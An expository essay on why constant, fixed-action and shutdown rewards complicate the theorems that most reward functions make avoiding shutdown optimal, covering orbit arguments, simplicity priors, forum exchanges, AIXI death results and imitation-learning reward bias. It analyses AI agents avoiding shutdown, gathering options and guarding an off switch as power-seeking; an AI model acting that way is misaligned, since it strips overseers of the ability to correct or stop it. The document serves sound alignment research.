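# Constant, fixed-action and shutdown rewards among the simplest reward functions

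## Rewards, simplicity priors and the claim that most goals favour power

A reward function assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, or to each state together with the action the agent takes there. Theorists use reward functions to represent an agent's goals and ask which choices score best. One widely discussed claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different goals have reason to use some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because those means help with almost any goal. Later papers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the thesis.

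Several mathematical results support versions of the claim that most goals favour power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that these "power-seeking theorems" make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, but that the idea behind them is right in an important way. The most relevant theorems here are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

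The claim that most goals favour power counts every reward function equally. If simple goals should instead get more weight than complicated ones, some of the most heavily weighted reward functions look like awkward cases for the claim: a reward that is the same everywhere, a reward for repeating one action, and a reward for being shut down. On the face of it, none of these gives an agent any reason to gain options.

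### An environment with five states

In a simple example, an agent can be in one of five states: Start, Shutdown, Fork, A or B. In every state it has two actions, left and right. At Start, left leads to Shutdown and right leads to Fork. Going right at Start can be thought of as waiting, because it delays the real decision by one step. At Fork, left leads to A and right leads to B. Shutdown, A and B are absorbing states, meaning that once the agent enters one, it stays there whichever action it takes. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In this example, the transitions involve no chance.

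A policy specifies which action to take in each state. With two actions in each of five states, there are 32 policies, but from Start they produce only three different courses of action: shut down, wait and then go to A, or wait and then go to B.

The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects over time, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35. Write R(s) for the reward in state s. Shutting down at once then has the return

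R(Start) + γR(Shutdown) + γ²R(Shutdown) + … = R(Start) + γ/(1 − γ) × R(Shutdown),

and waiting and then going to A has the return

R(Start) + γR(Fork) + γ²/(1 − γ) × R(A).

A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy has a higher return (or expected return, if chance is involved). As γ approaches 1, the terms with 1 − γ in the denominator become much larger than the rest, so the agent's return depends almost entirely on the state it ends up in.

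The simplest rewards to try out are those that pay 1 in one state and 0 in the others. There are five of them. At γ = 0.9 the returns are:

| State that pays 1 | Return from shutting down | Best return from waiting | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 9 | 0 | shut down |
| A | 0 | 8.1 | wait |
| B | 0 | 8.1 | wait |
| Fork | 0 | 0.9 | wait |
| Start | 1 | 1 | either |

Two of the three reward functions that reward exactly one end state make waiting optimal, because waiting keeps two end states reachable and shutting down leaves only one. The argument that most goals favour power uses the same reasoning.

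Power-seeking here means taking the action that keeps more future options open, including the option of staying in operation. Turner and colleagues measure it using the POWER of a state, which is roughly how well an agent starting there can do per time step, averaged over many possible goals. To calculate it, they take the best achievable return, subtract the reward for the starting state (which the agent didn't choose), average over a distribution of reward functions, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to keep the result finite. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, Shutdown has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and Fork has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Waiting is therefore power-seeking by this measure as well as by the informal definition.

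Shutdown is mathematically special only because of its position in the graph. Every figure above would stay the same if it were renamed "eat the candy". The theorems use only two facts about being off, that there is only one way to be off and that it lasts.

### The orbit argument

Five hand-picked rewards prove little about reward functions in general, so Turner and colleagues group reward functions into orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained from it by reassigning its values among the states. The five rewards in the table form one orbit because each assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the other four.

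If a far-sighted agent (γ at its limit of 1) strictly prefers shutdown under some reward function, that function gives Shutdown a higher reward than either A or B. Swapping the rewards of Shutdown and A gives another member of the same orbit, which makes waiting strictly better because the highest of the three rewards is now at A. Swapping Shutdown with B instead puts the highest reward at B and gives a second member that favours waiting. Neither swap turns two different functions into the same one, because each swap can be undone. So the orbit has at least two members that favour waiting for each one that favours shutdown. If waiting led to a thousand end states instead of two, the ratio would be at least a thousand to one by the same reasoning.

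The formal definition of "most" uses this kind of pairing. An action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with a rival action, when at least as many members of every orbit favour the action as favour the rival. Ties count for neither. It follows that the action is optimal, alone or tied with its rival, for at least half of every orbit. The result is strong because the condition must hold in every orbit, so no starting reward function has an orbit in which more members favour shutdown than the alternative.

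The claim that most goals favour power can fail when γ is well below 1. There are sixty ways to assign the reward values 0, 0, 0.97, 0.99 and 1 to the five states. As γ approaches 1, forty of these reward functions favour waiting and twenty favour shutting down, as the swap argument requires. At γ = 0.5, 28 favour waiting and 32 favour shutting down, because the step spent at Fork matters more to an impatient agent. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem for every discount factor, but it applies only where the larger set of futures contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including delays. Their result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward per step, which is the γ = 1 case.

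The orbit argument counts the members of an orbit but doesn't show which member a given agent will have. The reward function that gives 1 for Shutdown shares its orbit with four others, but an agent with that reward will still shut itself down. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states the alternative in general form, which is to start with credences over reward functions and derive from them a credence that any given act is optimal. If one member of each orbit gets most of the credence, it matters little which act is optimal for most of the others.

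The theorems extend from single reward functions to probability distributions over them, but this only partly answers the worry. The orbit of a distribution consists of that distribution with the states shuffled in every possible way, and the theorem is that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour waiting as favour shutdown. Someone who has a reason to use one particular distribution, such as the simplicity prior, and no use for its shuffled versions learns little from this.

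### Weighing goals by simplicity

The description length of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it on a chosen machine. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that halves a function's weight for each extra bit of description length, so a reward function with a description length of 20 bits gets eight times the weight of one with 23. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains why this prior is usable. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, every computable function gets some weight, and functions with shorter descriptions get more. The simplicity weight of a class of reward functions is the class's share of the prior.

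A simplicity prior can weight reward functions very differently than a plain count of them does. In an environment with a million states, almost all ways of assigning a reward of 0 or 1 to each state give a function that no program much shorter than a million bits can compute. But a function that gives a reward of 1 in every state takes only one line of code, however many states there are.

Any program for one machine runs on another if an interpreter is added, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that this changes the weights by at most a constant factor. That factor can be very large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of the theory, as expecting description lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and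 a difference of one hundred bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

The main reason to weigh goals this way is that counting them all equally seems arbitrary. Almost all the reward functions in a uniform count are noise, assigning numbers to states in no pattern, and nobody would ever write them down or want them. It seems odd to let them decide a question about what real agents will do. The count also depends on how finely one divides the world. Suppose the agent could choose among three slightly different ways of being off, each modelled as its own absorbing state. There would then be five end states, only two of them reachable by waiting. Of the five reward functions that give 1 in a single end state, three would favour shutdown.

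A simplicity prior is harder to justify for goals than for hypotheses, though. The universal prior comes from the theory of prediction, where it weighs hypotheses about the world, and preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data is sensible. Goals aren't true or false, so giving one more weight has to mean something else, most naturally that we are more likely to meet an agent that has it. Whether short programs are a good guide to that likelihood is partly an empirical question.

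The choice of machine is arbitrary too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers defining a natural machine as one that is easy to simulate on some reference machine, but observes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the usual reassurance that the constant introduced by changing machines stops mattering once the strings are long enough. This helps little with the rewards discussed here, because their descriptions are about as short as those of any reward.

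### The exchange between Ofer and Turner

The awkward cases came up in 2021, on an online forum for AI safety research, in a long argument between Alex Turner, the paper's first author, and a commenter who writes as Ofer. Turner, who has since withdrawn his support for parts of this work, had published a post called *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. It responds to Ofer's objection that, without a well-chosen distribution over rewards, the measure of power depends on arbitrary design choices. Turner answered that the agent's sensors and actuators, together with the way the world responds to them, determine how many states there are, so an observer can't choose the list. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an observer can't count being caught by a ghost as a vast number of different end states unless the agent's encoding of the game distinguishes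 them.

That deals with the three ways of being off, at least once somebody has built the agent. Ofer gave a harder example, in which each state of an environment also includes a complete log of the agent's actions so far. The log has no effect on what the agent can do, but it means that no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree with equally many branches at every point. In the five-state environment, an agent that has shut down can still go left or right to no effect, and each move adds an entry to the log. Ten moves after shutting down there are 1,024 possible states, the same number as ten moves after waiting, so there is no longer a majority of reward functions that favour waiting. Ofer found it absurd that a passive record could abolish instrumental convergence, and concluded that the problem was the way reward functions were counted. If they are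 weighted by how likely one is to meet an agent that pursues them, which would probably involve a simplicity prior, the log should stop mattering, because few simple goals refer to it.

Turner accepted the mathematics but drew a different conclusion. With a log that keeps recording even after the agent's destruction, a reward can single out any sequence of actions, so most rewards over the enlarged states really do favour nothing in particular. He used a construction by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper. For any policy, define a utility function over histories that equals 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches then maximises some utility function. It is very easy to write down goals over action histories that give no reason to seek power. Turner could think of one such goal over states, the reward that values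 dying above everything. He supposed that there were others but thought them much harder to find. He still expected instrumental convergence among the goals people might actually give an agent, perhaps because of a simplicity prior. He later doubted that such a prior would do all that Ofer wanted, since many rewards that refer to the log are also simple.

Ofer then pointed out that nobody needs a log to avoid instrumental convergence. Every constant function is a reward without it.

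Turner agreed with this and clarified his earlier remark. He had meant that rewards over states offer fewer qualitatively different ways of avoiding the incentive than rewards over histories do. He asked Ofer to write down a state-based reward for Pac-Man under which a far-sighted optimal player begins by circling the level counterclockwise. Such rewards provably exist, but they seem hard to specify.

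Turner seems right about variety, but counting the kinds of goals doesn't settle the matter once goals carry weights, because one kind may hold a large share of the weight by itself. Constant rewards are a single kind, but hardly any reward has a shorter program. A reward for shutdown needs only a way to recognise the shutdown state. A reward for repeating one action belongs to the class Turner called easy, yet it needs no log either, only a reward function that can read the agent's current action. Turner and colleagues define rewards over states alone, so this reward falls outside their theorems as stated. Neither man quantified any of this in the exchange, although Turner later proved a lower bound on the weight that a simplicity prior must give to power-seeking rewards.

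A reward is trivial if every policy has the same expected return under it. A constant reward in the five-state environment is an example. A reward is trivially satisfiable if it ranks some policies above others, but a very short policy achieves the best return. For instance, "always go left" is optimal under the reward that is 1 in Shutdown. A reward is degenerate if it is either trivial or trivially satisfiable.

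The exchange leaves two questions open. The first is how much of a simplicity prior falls on degenerate rewards, and whether all of them really leave an agent without a reason to gain options. The second is how to justify excluding these rewards. If their share is large, the claim that most simple goals favour power holds only if they are excluded, and excluding them needs a reason other than that the claim fails when they are included.

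## Constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal

Suppose the reward in the five-state environment is 1 in every state. At γ = 0.9, the agent's discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whether it shuts down at once, waits and goes to A, or waits and goes to B, so all 32 policies are optimal. Any other constant reward, such as 0 or −7, also makes every policy optimal, in an environment of any size.

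Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward trivial on a set of policies if J(π) = J(π′) for every two policies π and π′ in the set, where J(π) is the expected return of π. A reward can be trivial on one set but not on a larger one. For example, suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, and the agent has only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". Always going left leads to Shutdown and always going right leads to B, so both policies have a return of 0 and the reward is trivial on that pair. If the agent may also go right at Start and left at Fork, which gives a return of 8.1, the reward is no longer trivial. Below, "trivial" means trivial on the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, unless stated otherwise.

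Whether a reward is trivial depends on the environment as well as the set of policies. An agent that starts in Shutdown can't change which state it is in, so every reward over states is trivial for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same definition and applies "trivial" to an environment's dynamics as well as to rewards. It informally describes triviality as the absence of meaningful comparisons between policies.

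Skalse and colleagues needed the definition to set such rewards aside. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one function and lower it under the other. A constant reward can't belong to a hackable pair, because no switch changes its return. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them is trivial, and they call these exceptions "relatively uninteresting". That is fair in a theory about when a proxy for the true goal is safe to optimise, but being uninteresting is a weaker reason to leave a goal out of a theory about which goals an agent is likely to have.

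### Trivial rewards that are not constant

A trivial reward doesn't have to be constant. Choose any number V(s) for each state, and let the reward for moving from s to s′ be V(s) − γV(s′). Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the return is

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

The −γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the γV(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps only V(s₀) − γ^T V(s_T) remains, and the second term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and V is bounded. The return is therefore V(s₀) whatever the agent does. If chance affects the next state, the reward V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where E stands for the expected value, makes the average return V(s₀) as well.

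A small example is a separate environment with two states, A and B, where the agent can stay put or move to the other state. In it, γ = 0.9, V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10.

| Move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 − 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| A → B | 0 − 0.9 × 10 | −9 |
| B → A | 10 − 0.9 × 0 | 10 |
| B → B | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | 1 |

Every policy starting in A has a return of 0, even though these rewards seem to describe a goal. Moving to B gives −9, staying there gives 1 per step, and leaving gives 10. An agent that stays in A forever gets a return of 0, and one that moves to B and stays there gets −9 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Moving back and forth also returns 0, because each −9 is followed one step later by a 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The reward for each move exactly offsets the change in V(s), after discounting, so no sequence of moves gives a higher return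 than another.

A constant reward c is the special case in which V(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state.

The formula is well known as potential shaping, a term that a designer can add to any reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its end points. They also prove the converse, that if all infinite paths from the same state have the same return, the reward must be of this form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding a fixed amount k to the return of every path from a given state amounts to adding a shaping term with V equal to k in that state.

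When outcomes involve chance, no other rewards are trivial, provided the agent can reach every state. If every policy is optimal, then so is the policy that picks its actions at random, which has some chance of visiting every state. That policy can be optimal only if all the actions in each state are equally good. The return from a state s is then the same for every action, and we can call it V(s). The reward for any action in s must be V(s) minus the discounted value of what comes next, which is the formula again. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general theorem that implies this result. If two reward functions rank all policies identically, one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Multiplying a reward of 0 everywhere does nothing, so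 shaping and redistribution produce all the trivial rewards from it.

Rewards that depend only on the state, the kind Turner and colleagues study, allow fewer trivial rewards that are not constant, but some exist. In the five-state environment at γ = 0.9, let the reward be 1 in A and B, 0.9 in Shutdown, and 0 in Start and Fork. Shutting down then has a return of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and so does waiting, whichever end state the agent picks. At γ = 0.95 the same reward strictly favours waiting, which returns 18.05 against 17.1 for shutting down. A constant reward is trivial at every discount factor and in every environment where the run never ends, but it can matter a great deal if the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts.

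### Zero probability or positive weight

Because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, requiring two policies to have the same expected return puts one linear equation on the reward function. With rewards over states in the five-state environment at γ = 0.9, triviality comes down to two equations:

R(A) = R(B) and R(Shutdown) = 0.1 × R(Fork) + 0.9 × R(A).

In a trivial reward function, three of the five rewards can take any value, and they determine the other two. The trivial reward functions therefore form a three-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space. If the five rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution over the whole space, the probability of getting a trivial reward function is zero.

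The gap grows with the environment when rewards depend on states and actions. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards to choose, while a trivial reward function depends only on the |S| values of V. A reward function must therefore satisfy |S| × (|A| − 1) independent equations to be trivial. A lemma in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the same number for the dimensions in which policies can differ in how often they take each action in each state. With a million states and two actions, a random reward function would be trivial only if it happened to satisfy a million equations.

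Anyone who works with continuous distributions can therefore ignore trivial rewards without justifying it, because these rewards are possible but don't affect any probability. But a simplicity prior gives positive weight to each computable function, however small a set those functions form in the space of all rewards. The zero reward and other simple constants are among the individual functions with the most weight.

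A plain count includes some trivial rewards when only a few values are allowed. Of the 32 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the five states, four are trivial at γ = 0.9, namely the two constants and the two that differ from a constant only at Start. Each added state halves the constants' share of such a count.

A simplicity prior gives some trivial rewards very little weight. The program for a shaped reward must include a program for V, a few more instructions to compare one state with the next, and the value of γ. If V assigns patternless numbers to a million states, the program has to list them all, which makes it very long. Most of the trivial class's weight therefore comes from constant rewards and a few shaped rewards with a very simple V.

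### Where constants fall in the results on power

To prove his lower bound on the simplicity weight of power-seeking rewards, Turner compared reward functions that make power-seeking strictly optimal with those that favor a particular non-power-seeking action. He noted in a footnote that the two sets don't cover all computable reward functions. Constant rewards belong to neither set because they make every policy optimal.

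Constant rewards nevertheless satisfy his looser definition of "most". Under that definition, most reward functions favour waiting if at least half of every orbit gives waiting at least as much value as shutting down. Reassigning a constant reward's values among the states changes nothing, so its orbit contains only itself, and it values waiting and shutting down equally. The paper's stricter definition ignores ties, which leaves zero reward functions on each side in this orbit, and that satisfies the condition too. A constant reward is therefore consistent with the theorem but doesn't support the idea behind it.

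Only constant rewards have an orbit of size one. The trivial reward described above, with 1 in A and B and 0.9 in Shutdown, shares its orbit with 29 others. At γ = 0.9, waiting is strictly better under 14 of these 30 rewards, shutting down is strictly better under 13, and the two are tied under 3. The trivial reward's tie, unlike a constant's, depends on which state has which value.

The difference between strict and weak preference matters once goals carry weights. Suppose constants held 60 per cent of a simplicity prior. Waiting and shutting down would then each be optimal for at least 60 per cent of the weight, so waiting's share wouldn't show that most simple goals favour power. At most 40 per cent could strictly favour waiting. Shuffling the states wouldn't help, because constants would keep their 60 per cent in every shuffled version of the prior. To predict what agents do, the claim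 that most simple goals favour power has to concern strict preferences, and any weight on constants then counts against it.

Constant rewards don't reverse the tendency among the remaining goals. For a constant reward c, POWER equals c in every state. When each state's reward is drawn independently between 0 and 1, Fork's POWER exceeds Shutdown's by 1/6. If 60 per cent of the weight went instead to constants drawn from the same range, Fork's POWER would still exceed Shutdown's, but only by 1/15.

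### Kokotajlo's argument from the simplest function

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, responded to Turner's lower bound by sketching an argument that starts from the simplest reward function. Turner's construction takes a program for a reward that favours shutdown and adds a routine that swaps Shutdown with an end state reachable by waiting. The new program computes a reward that favours waiting and is longer only by the length of the routine.

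Kokotajlo wanted to compare power-seeking rewards with two classes that matter for AI safety: "inner-aligned" functions, under which an AI system does its best to achieve the objective its designers trained it on, and functions that match human interests. He guessed that the simplest reward function of any kind is at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest function in either class. If the swap adds 15 bits, the simplest power-seeking reward is still at least 5 bits simpler than the simplest function in either class, so it gets at least 32 times the weight. He added that the swap doesn't really add 15 bits. The argument depends on the swap adding fewer bits than the difference between the simplest function and the simplest aligned one, which he thought likely for messy, realistic training environments.

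Turner liked the idea and found the conclusion plausible, but he saw a problem with the starting point. The simplest reward function is probably constant, and swapping states leaves a constant reward unchanged, so every policy remains optimal. He suspected that other very simple functions also make both power-seeking and its alternative optimal.

A reward that is 1 at Start and 0 elsewhere also makes every policy optimal, because every run begins at Start and leaves it at once. Swapping Shutdown with A leaves this reward unchanged. Swapping Start with A turns it into one that strictly favours waiting, but the construction doesn't use that swap. No swap can make a constant reward favour waiting, because it has the same value in every state.

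Kokotajlo then tentatively proposed starting from the simplest function that doesn't make both options optimal, which he thought was probably the simplest function that doesn't make everything optimal. The exchange on this point ended there. The repair seems sound in principle, but it reduces the margin. His illustrative figures leave a margin of 5 bits, so the argument fails if the simplest reward with a strict preference favours shutdown and is 5 or more bits longer than the constant. If that reward favours waiting, no swap is necessary and the margin is much wider. Either way, the argument compares only the simplest members of classes, whereas the weight of a class is the sum over all its members.

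### What an indifferent agent does

If every policy is optimal, an observer can't predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that the agent is optimal. A prediction also requires a tie-breaking rule, which the reward function doesn't supply. No behaviour is evidence against the zero reward, which is a known problem for researchers who try to infer an agent's preferences from what it does.

Suppose the agent chooses at random among equally good actions. In the five-state environment, it shuts down at the first step half the time and ends up in A or B a quarter of the time each. In a larger environment where each step carries a 1-in-10 chance of entering shutdown, the chance that a run is still going after 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. This results entirely from the share of random choices that lead to shutdown, though an observer might conclude that the agent has a goal of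 shutting down. If the chance were one in a million per step, half of all runs would last for more than about 690,000 steps.

Another rule is to take the first action on a list. The agent in the five-state environment then shuts down if left is listed first, but waits and goes to B if right is listed first, even though its goal is the same.

An agent may also break ties by doing whatever it did before. For example, it might have learned to gather resources and guard its off switch while it had some other goal. If a constant reward replaces that goal, every policy is optimal, including the old behaviour, so the agent may keep guarding the switch even though it no longer has a reason to. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing its history.

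A constant reward gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown or to accept it. This indifference doesn't make the agent safe while it runs. If it controlled the gates of a dam, it would have no reason to avoid flooding the valley, and if it chose actions at random, it would probably open the gates at some point.

Small changes to a constant reward can also end the agent's indifference. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, while multiplying it by a tiny negative number reverses the ranking. Both products can be arbitrarily close to zero everywhere, so an almost constant reward can determine an optimal agent's choices as fully as one with large differences. If a designer adds a very small independent random amount to the reward of each state, the tie disappears, and a far-sighted agent in the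 five-state environment prefers waiting with probability 2/3, the same as without the constant.

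## Constant payments when the run can end

So far, a constant reward has meant one that is the same in every state, including Shutdown. But many reward programs run only while the agent does. If such a program returns 1 at every step, the rewards stop when someone switches the agent off, so Shutdown gets a reward of 0 even though nobody chose that number. Textbooks use the same convention. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

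"Constant" can therefore mean a payment that goes on forever or a payment that stops when the run does. If the agent earns c per step for T steps and nothing afterwards, its return is

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, a run of ten steps returns about 9.56 and an endless run returns 100, so a positive c makes it optimal to keep the run going. With c = −1 the same runs return −9.56 and −100, so the best the agent can do is end the run at once. In the five-state environment at γ = 0.9, the returns are:

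| Payment per step while running | Payment per step in Shutdown | Return from shutting down at once | Return from waiting | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | wait |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −10 | shut down |

More generally, if the agent receives d per step in Shutdown, the return is [c + (d − c)γ^T]/(1 − γ). The return depends on the run length T unless d = c, so the reward is trivial only if it stays the same after the run ends. The sign of c matters because the convention sets d to 0. An agent that received −1 per step while running would try to stay on if it received −2 per step in Shutdown.

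The shaping formula gives the same result, because the term −γ^T V(s_T) vanishes in an endless run but remains if the run stops at step T. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this leftover term can change which policies are optimal, unless runs always end in a state where V is 0. For a similar reason, *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting the average reward from every reward to speed up learning only in endless tasks.

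When c is −1, the reward is 0 in Shutdown and −1 in every other state. Adding 1 to the reward in every state makes it 1 in Shutdown and 0 elsewhere, without changing the ranking of policies. A program that contains no reference to shutdown can therefore give an agent the same goal as one that rewards shutdown.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how the reward's sign affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI applies a simplicity prior to environments rather than goals. Some programs in this prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1.

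Suppose that after some action the model assigns probability 0.6 to one observation, 0.3 to another, and 0 to all others. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, which they define as the environment sending no more percepts. A percept is an observation together with a reward. The agent chooses each action in response to the percepts so far, so it can't act again if the next percept never arrives.

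Their Theorem 5 shows that this is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. They assign the missing probability to a new "death percept" that gives a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Every policy keeps the same value, because the change only adds terms multiplied by a reward of 0. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even though that number appears nowhere in its model.

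The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment. They assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action always has a nonzero value, which excludes a reward function that is 0 everywhere.

- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7). That action has a value of 0, and by assumption some other action has a positive value.
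- If every reward is negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes such an action (Theorem 8), because every alternative has a negative value.

The paper's introduction describes the suicidal case as rewards between −1 and 0, but the proof needs them to be strictly below 0, because otherwise an endless life with rewards of 0 could have the same value as death.

Neither theorem covers mere risks. An agent with varied positive rewards may accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a large enough prize. A constant payment allows a stronger conclusion, because the expected return is then

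c × [P(running at step 0) + γP(running at step 1) + γ²P(running at step 2) + …].

If c is positive, the agent has no prize to weigh against the risk, and only its chances of still running affect the return.

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do. When the run can end, however, shifting rewards from the range 0–1 to below 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

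AIXI has to learn about its environment from the steps it survives. Suppose it compares an environment that has a 10 per cent chance of death at each step with a safe one that is otherwise identical. After it survives 20 steps, the odds it gives the dangerous environment have fallen to 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, of their initial value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero whatever the real risk. With a constant positive reward, AIXI would therefore give less and less weight to a risk it kept surviving, though it might still avoid dangerous actions it had never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

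Something similar can happen in practical systems. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals in runs that end if the agent fails. The standard method ignored how much of the future is lost to failure, so it overestimated how well the agent would do. Correcting this helped agents both survive and reach their goals.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should count as death. A hypothesis may stop making predictions without implying that the agent dies, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They propose treating the missing 0.1 as ignorance about how the agent's history continues. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations and uses the lowest expected return.

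If the possible rewards are a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. A constant nonzero reward c doesn't meet that condition. Every continuation gives c forever, so all policies tie again, whether c is positive or negative.

In one of their examples, the better policy depends on whether missing probability means death or ignorance. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, the missing continuations give a reward of at least 1 per step,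 since the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

The suicidal result also disappears. With rewards between −1 and 0, the missing probability counts as −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it. Adding a constant to every reward now raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their proposal applies only to probability that the agent's model leaves unassigned. If an agent models Shutdown as a state that gives a reward of 0, no probability is missing and a constant payment has the same effect as in the table. The paper gives a good reason to doubt that AIXI's missing probability represents death, but the end of a run can still matter under a constant payment.

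### Evidence from imitation learning

Researchers found the same effect in imitation learning, where an algorithm learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner gets a higher reward for actions with a higher D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative.

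Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that existing methods implicitly gave a reward of 0 after a run ended. The positive formula therefore encouraged the learner to prolong the run, and the negative one encouraged it to finish early, however well or badly it imitated the expert. They demonstrated this on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose run ends if it gets into a bad pose. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the positive formula gave a constant reward of about 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the learner reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed a method that copies the expert's actions directly.

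They solved this by representing the absorbing state explicitly and learning a reward for it too. If that reward is r, reaching the end adds γr/(1 − γ) to the value of the last step. In two robot-arm tasks where the goal was to finish quickly, the positive formula failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the new method learned to imitate the expert. Zero was still the standard value after the end of a run, however, according to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023).

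Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested constant payments of both signs in five small grid worlds. They trained three agents for each combination and recorded 20 runs from each agent. The success rates were:

| Task | What ends the run | Constant of +0.69 | Constant of −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
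| DoorKey | reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | opening any of four doors, only one of them correct | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | opening the blue door, which is correct only after the red one | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

The negative constant worked perfectly where reaching the goal was easy and was the only way to end the run. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door first ends the run sooner than completing the task, and the agents never succeeded. In DoorKey, no wrong action ends the run, so the low score there probably means that most agents failed to find how to end it. Jena and colleagues also found that the learned absorbing-state reward, which is the same for every kind of ending, led to success in only 26 per cent of runs in GoToDoor.

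*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect in two test environments that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or enter a terminal state. Runs last at most ten steps. The best policy is to move back and forth if the rewards are +1 and to enter the terminal state at the first opportunity if they are −1.

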